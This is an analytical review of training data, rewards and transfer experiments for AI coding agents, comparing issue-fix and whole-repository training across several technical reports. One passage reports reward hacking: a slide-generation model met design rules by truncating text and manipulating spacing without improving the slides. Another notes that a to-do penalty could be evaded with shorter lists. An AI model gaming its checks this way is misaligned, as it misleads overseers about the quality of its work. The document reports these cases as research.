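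The measure behind C is called propagation cost because a change to one function can affect every function that depends on it. Someone maintaining a program would usually want a low value. RepoFactory favors a high value in the original project, because an agent then has to get more parts working together. The agent's score comes from the tests, so writing a more tangled program than the original doesn't change it. The club's better program could even get a higher C than the worse one, because the better program's calendar, email and invoice all reach the database through the bookings module.

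There is some evidence that S tracks difficulty. When the developers ran a strong model five times on each task, it earned full marks in 23.0% of attempts on the fifth of tasks with the smallest scope, as measured by S, and 13.4% on the fifth with the largest. In a trial with 500 repositories, repairing invalid tasks raised the number of repositories that became valid tasks from 169 to 347. But the developers acknowledge that their measures describe a task only broadly and don't identify which abilities it requires, so a high Q isn't evidence that a task teaches design.

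### What laboratories disclose about their training mixes

The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes the coding tasks used to train a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Before the model learned to act as an agent, it trained on about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests, roughly 160 billion tokens after filtering. For reinforcement learning, the team built more than 10,000 environments from real issues in nine programming languages, with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. It also built several thousand command-line tasks for an agent.

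The team sorted the issues into bug fixes, new features, refactoring and other work, and added any requirements a solution must meet to pass the tests. As in Scale-SWE, this settles some of the requirements and interfaces in advance. In refactoring tasks the agent at least has to change the code's structure, though the tests don't check whether the new structure is better. The report doesn't describe an environment for building a whole repository from scratch, although some command-line tasks may involve writing small programs.

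The mix of tasks is even narrower in *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). The model's reinforcement learning for coding used two kinds of task that require little design: short competition-style programming problems with hidden tests, and issue-fix tasks in existing repositories.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it chose training tasks to reflect the most common ways people use its product, and that these cover many parts of software engineering that popular benchmarks leave out. In Cursor's own benchmark, which consists of work by its engineers, the median task changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench, and has a description of only 390 characters. If the training tasks are similar, the agent has to work out much more of what the user wants than in a typical issue-fix task. But much of the benchmark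 comes from work in large existing codebases, so it probably involves little greenfield design.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its training method in more detail than its training tasks. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate more than ten of them. The description doesn't show what share of the coding tasks were issue fixes.

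The developers of the strongest closed models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have published very little about their training mixes. Claims about what "today's agents" never practice are therefore based only on public datasets and a few technical reports.

### Rewards for quality

Most published rewards for code depend on whether it works. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for code, divides the field into code generation, understanding, maintenance, security and testing, with no separate category for design. It finds that functional correctness is the reward that code generation methods have in common. It recommends using preference rewards, which reflect a judgment of quality, only for secondary goals, and giving them only when the code runs correctly.

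Cursor is the clearest exception among the laboratories. It rewards Composer 2 for writing code that is correct, succinct and consistent with software engineering principles. It also rewards coding style and penalizes the agent for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. This penalty directly encourages the agent to finish what it plans, although the agent could also avoid it by writing shorter lists. Cursor also trains the agent to summarize its progress when a session gets long. The final reward applies to these summaries too, so training favors summaries that preserve what the agent needs later. This may help an agent keep track of its plan on a large project.

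Another part of Composer 2's reward could discourage long projects, because it penalizes effort. The penalty is

((1 + kx)^(1 – q) – 1) / (k(1 – q))

where x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 1/2 (values chosen here for easy arithmetic), the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, while going from 99 to 102 units costs only 0.3. The agent therefore has a reason to be quick with easy requests but loses little by continuing a long job. A penalty that rose in a straight line would be harder on greenfield work.

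The effect of a quality reward also depends on the training algorithm. Many algorithms run several attempts at a task and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a broken program earns 0 points, a working program earns 1, and a well-structured working program earns 1.1.

| Four attempts | Rewards | Difference from average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
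| Two fail, two pass | 0, 0, 1, 1 | –0.5, –0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | –1, –1, +1, +1 |
| All pass, two have good structure | 1, 1, 1.1, 1.1 | –0.05, –0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | –1, –1, +1, +1 |

With the bonus, the model can still learn from tasks it always solves. But some algorithms divide by the standard deviation, which gives a tenth of a point for structure as much influence as the difference between success and failure. Cursor leaves out this division because it greatly magnifies small differences in behavior among equally correct attempts. If a judge's opinion of the structure is mostly noise, the division would magnify that noise too.

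Rewarding quality also requires a way to measure it. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, DeepSeek wrote rubrics and had the model itself grade attempts against them, while training it to grade better. Its description of this method doesn't mention software design, but a rubric could include a criterion such as whether only one module reads the database.

The GLM-5 team's results suggest that such judges are weakest on subjective criteria. To evaluate websites, the team had an agent click through each one and check it against a list of requirements. On 130 requirements, the agent agreed with human experts 94% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about visual quality. Code structure is probably closer to visual quality than to a requirement such as "the button opens the calendar."

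The same team did reward good design when training a model, but for slides rather than software. The rules covered spacing, color and the size of elements on the finished slide, and a separate check detected unusual gaps. The model learned to satisfy the rules without improving the slides, for example by cutting off overlong text or manipulating the spacing, so the team had to close these loopholes. Afterwards, people preferred the model's slides to those of an earlier GLM model 67.5% of the time. Simple rules can therefore improve a design if someone checks for such loopholes.

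A more modest idea is to use tools programmers already have. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes rewarding an agent after each step according to changes in the errors these tools report, along with measures of whether it picked the right piece of code and edited it safely. Before any test ran, a type checker, for example, could report some of the mismatches between files that were common in RepoGenesis. It would not distinguish between the club's two programs, since neither has such an error.

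### Skills from pre-training and undisclosed data

An agent can be good at something that its training tasks never require. Pre-training data includes a vast amount of finished software, along with documentation and discussions in which developers defend their designs. In ZeroRepo, for example, o3-mini could divide large projects into modules. A cell marked "given" therefore means that the environment can't teach the skill, though the model may still have it.

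Pre-training has gaps too. A finished repository shows the design its developers chose but seldom the ones they rejected. Its history may show how much work later changes took, but a model has to connect those changes with a decision made years earlier. An agent may also know about good structure and not use it. The models in the ProgramBench experiments had presumably read many well-organized projects, yet they tended to put their code in very few files.

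Undisclosed training data is harder to account for. Claude Opus 5, for example, did well at designing and building whole projects in E2E-SWE, but its scores don't show whether Anthropic trained it on thousands of similar tasks or it learned mainly from pre-training and practice on existing code. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by experimenting on open models. Even if they don't fully know a model's earlier training, they can train copies of it on different sets of tasks and attribute any difference between the copies to those sets.

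## Whether training on one kind of task improves the other

Researchers can check whether practice at fixing bugs makes an agent better at building software by training copies of one model on different tasks and testing every copy on both kinds of work. If a copy trained only on issue fixes also improves at building libraries, the training has *transferred*. In most experiments so far, the copies learned by imitating a stronger model's trajectories.

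The building benchmarks in these experiments leave few design decisions to the agent. Most of them supply the names of the functions to write, and ProgramBench supplies a finished program to copy. A higher score therefore shows that a model has become better at writing and checking a lot of code, but is little evidence of whether the model can settle requirements or choose an architecture.

### Issue-fix training and Commit-0

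A Commit-0 task is a Python library with empty functions for the agent to fill in. If the tennis club's program were one, the agent would find a file `bookings.py` containing the line `def bookings_between(first_day, last_day):` followed only by `pass`. Nobody divides the work into steps for the agent.

The benchmark has 54 libraries, so if the score counted finished libraries, each one would add about 1.9 points. Reported scores often differ by less than that, so they are probably averages of the share of tests passed.

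*HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 model, trained on different datasets. It tested them on fixing issues (SWE-bench Verified), writing tests that reproduce issues (SWT-Bench Verified) and filling in libraries (the smaller Lite version of Commit-0). The training sets SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith contain only issue fixes, SWE-Playground contains all three kinds of work, and Hybrid-Gym contains none of them.

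| Training set | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Verified | Commit-0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0% | 9.01% | 8.34% |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6% | 2.77% | 9.58% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 34.4% | 4.39% | 11.56% |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 40.2% | 10.62% | 12.38% |
| SWE-Playground | 704 | 31.2% | 16.17% | 13.95% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 32.4% | 16.86% | 13.45% |

Training on the issue-fix sets raised the model's score on issue fixes by 14 to 33 points and its score on building libraries (Commit-0) by 1 to 4. Some of the bug-fixing skill carried over to building, and more did with the larger issue-fix sets. But SWE-Playground did better on Commit-0 than SWE-smith with a seventh as many trajectories, so the kind of practice matters as well as the amount. SWE-Playground's trajectories are also longer, averaging about 39,000 tokens compared with 18,000 for SWE-Gym and 14,000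 for R2E-Gym.

Two papers report different gains from SWE-smith on Commit-0. In the table above, it adds 4.0 points to a starting score of 8.34%, nearly three quarters of what SWE-Playground adds. Zhu and colleagues, who built SWE-Playground, reported a gain of only 0.9 points for SWE-smith and 3.8 points for SWE-Playground, from a starting score of 6.62%. SWE-Playground adds more than the issue-fix sets in both papers, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

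Training on two of the issue-fix sets, SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, made the model worse at writing tests. Going by its scores on SWT-Bench Verified, the model solved about 39 tasks before training on SWE-Gym and about 12 after. Zhu and colleagues saw the same losses on SWT-Bench Lite, where the share of changed lines that the model's tests ran also fell, from 24.8% to 10.3% after SWE-Gym and to 15.0% after R2E-Gym. Perhaps a model that has practiced only on patches to source code tends to write one even when asked for a test. Training on SWE-smith, which also consists of issue fixes, slightly improved test writing, so the loss isn't inevitable.

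### Four tasks without any bug fixing

Hybrid-Gym's results are surprising because its tasks are so modest. Xie and colleagues wanted tasks that were cheap to produce, so they avoided anything that requires installing a whole project. There are four:

- In function localization, the agent reads a short description of a function that leaves out its name, finds the function among an average of 2,925 in the codebase, and writes a documentation comment for it.
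- In issue localization, it reads a bug report and leaves a comment with a plan for the fix. The comment must be in a file that the developers changed.
- In dependency search, it finds every function or class that a given function calls directly and puts a comment above each one.
- In function generation, it rewrites the body of one deleted function, and tests run the function in a separate script.

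In three of these tasks, the agent never changes working code. To see what each task contributes, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 500 trajectories from one task at a time.

| Training task | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Verified | Commit-0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.23% | 4.80% |
| Issue fixing (SWE-Gym) | 10.6% | 0.69% | 8.61% |
| Function localization | 12.8% | 3.00% | 8.74% |
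| Issue localization | 9.6% | 2.31% | 9.09% |
| Dependency search | 6.4% | 2.31% | 9.25% |
| Function generation | 7.8% | 2.54% | 9.25% |

All five kinds of practice raised the Commit-0 score by about the same amount. Writing comments above functions improved library building as much as writing the functions did, and slightly more than fixing bugs did. Writing comments seems unlikely to teach a model how to build a library. More likely, the model had been failing for elementary reasons, and it could learn to use the tools from almost any successful trajectory.

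Other figures support this. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhu and colleagues found that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model submitted no patch in 45.8% of tasks. In Xie and colleagues' runs, the same model avoided loops (making the same call three times in a row) in only 60.4% of tasks, but in 97.6% after training on all of Hybrid-Gym. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 70.6% to 98.2% with Hybrid-Gym training, but only to 76.2% with SWE-Gym training.

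The researchers' ablations support the same conclusion. When they removed the file edits from the function localization trajectories and had the agent give its answer in a message instead, the benefit for issue-fixing collapsed. Trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini made the student model worse. o3-mini often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns, so the student learned to think without calling a tool. When the researchers put each thought in the same turn as the action that followed it, the same trajectories helped.

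Training on short programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark transferred poorly to issue-fixing, even when the problems were placed inside a dummy repository. Training on writing documentation for functions in real codebases helped more. Training across many repositories helped more than training on a few, but using the same repositories as SWE-bench gave no advantage. Training on the longest quarter of the trajectories also helped more than training on the shortest quarter. All these ablations were scored on 50 easy SWE-bench tasks, so a single task changes the score by 2 points. They measure transfer to issue-fixing and can't show what transfers to building.

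Xie and colleagues say the transfer occurs because the three kinds of work consist of similar actions. For each task, they had o3-mini classify the actions in 200 successful trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Share of actions | SWE-bench | SWT-Bench | Commit-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the repository | 49.1% | 40.3% | 27.3% |
| Writing the solution | 12.7% | 16.2% | 53.8% |
| Checking the solution | 27.6% | 25.9% | 10.9% |
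| Reasoning | 6.0% | 11.4% | 1.3% |
| Running existing code | 4.7% | 6.3% | 3.7% |

The first two columns are alike, but more than half of the actions on Commit-0 write code, so the paper is wrong that exploration takes the largest share in all three. Claude made about 36 edits per library, compared with fewer than 4 per issue. To explore, it mostly searched for text inside files on SWE-bench, but mostly listed folders and looked for files by name on Commit-0. An agent that trains on issue fixes gets some practice at every kind of action it needs for a library, but very little at making dozens of edits that have to fit together.

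### From building to fixing

In the small models, training on building improves fixing about as much as training on fixing improves building. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of SWE-Playground. In the "building" trajectories, an agent adds features step by step to a project that starts with empty functions.

| Training trajectories | Number | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Lite | Commit-0 Lite |
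|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8% | 0.72% | 5.21% |
| Building | 280 | 8.6% | 2.54% | 7.50% |
| Issue fixing | 213 | 11.0% | 0.72% | 6.81% |
| Building and issue fixing | 493 | 11.0% | – | – |
| All, including reproduction tests and whole libraries | 704 | 17.0% | 4.48% | 8.46% |

Training on building tasks raised the issue-fixing score by 6.8 points, about three quarters of the gain from training on issue-fixing. Training on issue-fixing produced 70% of the Commit-0 gain that training on building tasks did. The Commit-0 figures are uncertain because the two trained models differ by only 0.7 points and because Xie and colleagues report 9.25% for the building-only model, while Zhu and colleagues report 7.50%.

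Adding the 280 building trajectories to the 213 issue fixes didn't raise the issue-fixing score. Adding 183 trajectories of writing reproduction tests and 28 of writing whole libraries then raised it by 6 points. Zhu and colleagues credit both the tests and the libraries. The tests probably account for most of the gain, since they are more numerous and closer to issue-fixing, but nobody trained a version with only one of the two. More trajectories alone can't explain the gain, since adding the building trajectories didn't raise the score.

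For a model that starts at 1.8%, the result could again come from learning basic tool use. A stronger model is a better test because it can already use the tools.

### The same comparison on a stronger model

*From Repositories to Training Environments* compares RepoFactory's whole-project tasks with six sets of issue-fix tasks. The developers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on each of the seven sets. Without further training, the model resolves 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The same teacher model, Qwen3.8-Max, produced all the trajectories, and the developers cleaned them in the same way. They trained each issue-fix copy on 11,000 trajectories and the RepoFactory copy on 10,947, so differences in teacher or quantity can't explain the result.

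| Training data | NL2Repo-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 65.8 | 42.4 | 59.7 | 33.7 |
| OpenSWE | 25.2 | 64.6 | 40.5 | 57.0 | 37.1 |
| R2E | 22.6 | 62.0 | 40.5 | 59.7 | 29.2 |
| ScaleSWE | 24.0 | 56.2 | 40.9 | 51.3 | 29.2 |
| SWE-smith | 22.6 | 59.4 | 39.0 | 55.3 | 31.5 |
| SWE-rebench | 23.1 | 68.8 | 42.0 | 59.0 | 29.2 |
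| SWE-rebench-v2 | 24.0 | 62.4 | 36.8 | 54.0 | 33.7 |
| RepoFactory | 46.4 | 72.2 | 47.6 | 61.0 | 40.5 |

On NL2Repo-Bench, where the agent builds a library from a document, training on any of the issue-fix sets changed the score by at most 1.4 points, while training on RepoFactory nearly doubled it. This looks like strong evidence that training on bug fixes doesn't help agents build software.

But the issue-fix sets mostly failed to improve issue-fixing too. Five of the six lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified (ScaleSWE by almost 10 points), and all six lowered it on SWE-bench Pro. If training on a dataset doesn't make a model better at fixing bugs, the results can't show whether skill at fixing bugs transfers. The model may already have learned nearly all it could from tasks of this kind, in which case training it to imitate another 11,000 attempts might only degrade what it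 had learned. Or the tasks may be poor, because they state the fix or have faulty tests. Either explanation would account for much of the result without assuming any difference between fixing and building.

Training on SWE-rebench was the exception, raising the SWE-bench Verified score by 3.0 points while the NL2Repo-Bench score fell by 0.7. We would expect this if bug-fixing skill doesn't transfer to design, but 3 points is only 15 tasks, and the same copy of the model did slightly worse on both other issue-fixing benchmarks.

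RepoFactory's gains on issue-fixing are more convincing. It added 6.4 points on Verified and 5.2 on Pro without any issue-fix trajectories, and it beat all six issue-fix sets on every benchmark in the table. This makes sense, since agents that build a library also have to fix their own mistakes. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual was only 1.3 points, perhaps because RepoFactory's projects are all in Python.

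The large gain on NL2Repo-Bench mostly shows the benefit of training on tasks like the benchmark's. RepoFactory's tasks have almost the same format, including the supplied function names, and most of the design decisions are already made. The developers left out projects from established benchmarks, so the model didn't simply see the answers during training.

The model also learned from a much stronger teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, which scores 55.9 on NL2Repo-Bench and 85.6 on Verified. Training closed 70% of the gap between them on NL2Repo-Bench and 32% on Verified. The model's NL2Repo-Bench score was still rising when the data ran out, from 36.5 with 3,000 training environments to 46.4 with 5,577, but imitating this teacher could raise it only a little further.

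The developers also tested whether the structure of the projects matters. They revised 1,000 tasks over twelve rounds to make the original programs either larger or more interconnected, and trained on 2,000 trajectories taken at four stages of each process. The NL2Repo-Bench score rose from 30.2 to 32.9 with larger projects and to 32.5 with more interconnected ones. The larger projects led to longer trajectories, but the more interconnected ones didn't. This weakly suggests that a model may learn something from making parts work together that it doesn't learn from writing more code, but the differences are small and the scores for interconnected projects went up and down between the first and last stages.

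### Older and newer models

Zhao and colleagues found much better transfer from fixing to building than the RepoFactory comparison showed. They compared an earlier model trained on Scale-SWE, their issue-fix dataset, with models trained on DeNovoSWE, their whole-repository dataset. They tested the models on NL2Repo-Bench and on Doc2Repo, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent writes a repository from its documentation.

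| Starting model | Training | Doc2Repo | NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Issue fixing (Scale-SWE) | 29.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Whole repositories (DeNovoSWE) | 47.2% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 43.8% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Whole repositories (DeNovoSWE) | 50.0% | 27.1% |

Training the older model on issue fixes raised its NL2Repo-Bench score by 14.0 points, three quarters of the gain from training it to write whole repositories. In the RepoFactory comparison, training the newer model on trajectories from the same issue-fix tasks added 0.2 points. The two experiments used different teachers, harnesses and numbers of trajectories, but the starting models probably explain most of the difference. The older model started at 4.3%, so it had a lot to learn about the basics of working as an agent, which issue fixes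 can teach. The newer model started at 23.5%, slightly above the older model's score after training on whole repositories.

The gain from DeNovoSWE also shrank, from 18.7 points on the older model to 3.6 on the newer one. Either kind of training would therefore help a strong model less than results from weak models suggest.

DeNovoSWE and RepoFactory both consist of whole Python projects, and both teams trained the newer model on about 11,000 trajectories. Yet DeNovoSWE added only 3.6 points on NL2Repo-Bench, while RepoFactory added 22.6. DeNovoSWE's gain is closer to the 1.4 points from OpenSWE, the best of the issue-fix sets, than to RepoFactory's. So the type of task can't fully explain RepoFactory's gain. DeNovoSWE's teacher was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while RepoFactory's came from the same family as the student, and the two teams tested in different harnesses. No experiment has separated the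 effects of these differences.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether imperfect attempts are useful for training. Strong agents seldom pass every test when they rebuild a whole repository, so a strict filter discards most attempts at hard projects. Training only on trajectories that passed at least 95% of the tests led to a score of 25.0% on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 26.4% for a threshold of 60%. The best result, 27.1%, came from a threshold that varied with difficulty, from 90% for the easiest projects to 60% for the hardest. SERA's finding that a trajectory can be valuable without a correct result therefore seems to hold, at least loosely, for whole repositories.

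### Training compared with a fixed workflow

Better instructions can sometimes replace training. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on ProgramGym's program-rebuilding tasks, then tested the original and trained models on ProgramBench in two harnesses. Claude Code lets the model organize its own work, while Program-Agent imposes a fixed workflow of investigation, writing and comparison, here with five rounds of writing. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

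| | Claude Code | Program-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.87% | 55.71% |
| Trained model | 42.84% | 56.25% |

Training on ProgramGym added 8 points when the model organized its own work, but only half a point when the workflow organized it. The workflow added 21 points without any training. Much of what the model learned was therefore probably how to organize the work, which the workflow already provides. If the model had become much better at writing programs, it should have stayed clearly ahead of the untrained model with the workflow too.

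The repeated comparisons seem to be the important part, as checking was in Lyu and colleagues' experiments with subagents. The trained model scored 43.49% in Program-Agent with a single round of writing, about the same as in Claude Code, and 54.13% with three rounds.

The workflow doesn't help every model this much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the teacher, scored 57.68% in Claude Code and gained only 1.3 points from Program-Agent. The teacher may already check its work thoroughly, or both models may have reached a limit that the workflow can't raise.

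After training, the model reproduced more of the typical program but came close to finishing fewer programs. In Claude Code, the number of programs on which it passed at least 95% of the tests fell from 7 of 200 to 3. With such small numbers this could be chance, though a user who needs a working replacement would care more about those few programs than about the average. The evaluation covered only ProgramBench, so it doesn't show whether practice at rebuilding programs also improved bug-fixing.

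### Reinforcement learning on a larger model

The results described so far all come from imitation, and none of the student models has more than 35 billion parameters. Transfer from work on existing code looks more favorable in an experiment that used reinforcement learning on a far larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks that experts wrote for Surge AI, the researchers' company. The agent changes an existing repository in 1,000 of the tasks and produces some result in a command-line environment in the other 700.

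The reward is the share of the new checks that the agent's work passes, but it drops to zero if any test of existing behavior fails. An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 new checks gets 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks an existing feature gets 0. Partial credit matters because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward among eight attempts at each task. If an agent fully solves a task 5% of the time, a pass-or-fail reward would give all eight attempts the same score in 66% of cases.

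| Benchmark | Work required | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Issue fixes across several files | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Large features in existing repositories | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Varied command-line work | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, with up to 10 hours per task | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Of these benchmarks, SWE-Marathon is the closest to greenfield work. Its tasks include rebuilding libraries and cloning whole products, along with some machine learning and optimization, and none of the training tasks were that large. The smallest gain was on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark most like the repository tasks, so the improvement wasn't limited to the format the model had practiced.

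The evidence about building is still thin. SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks, and the model went from solving one to solving five, which is not statistically significant on its own. Surge AI, which was testing its own product, did one training run and one test run per benchmark. No copy of the model was trained on only the command-line tasks or only the repository tasks, so the command-line tasks may have contributed as much as the repository tasks, or more. The repository tasks also differ from typical issue-fix tasks, since their descriptions list exact interfaces, edge cases and behavior that must not change.

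Mehta and colleagues compared trajectories from before and after training to see what the model had learned. On DeepSWE, the original model mostly failed by a small margin, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. One task had 20 requirements, including two functions that had to belong to a particular object. The original model wrote both functions but put them elsewhere in the file, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all the tests.

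In a SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a program to unpack compressed files but had none to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor to make some. The researchers conclude that the model already had the necessary technical knowledge and learned to finish the job by checking every requirement and finding its own ways to test the result. They chose these examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the examples illustrate this explanation more than they test it.

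A small improvement in care can have a large effect on a big project. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements, independently of the others, it meets them all 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 98%, it meets them all 67% of the time. By making an agent more careful, practice on existing code could considerably raise its scores on whole systems without teaching it anything about designing them.

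An earlier result from the same group fits this explanation. They trained a model on long office tasks that involved no software engineering, so it can't have learned how to find a bug or write a patch from them, yet its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.
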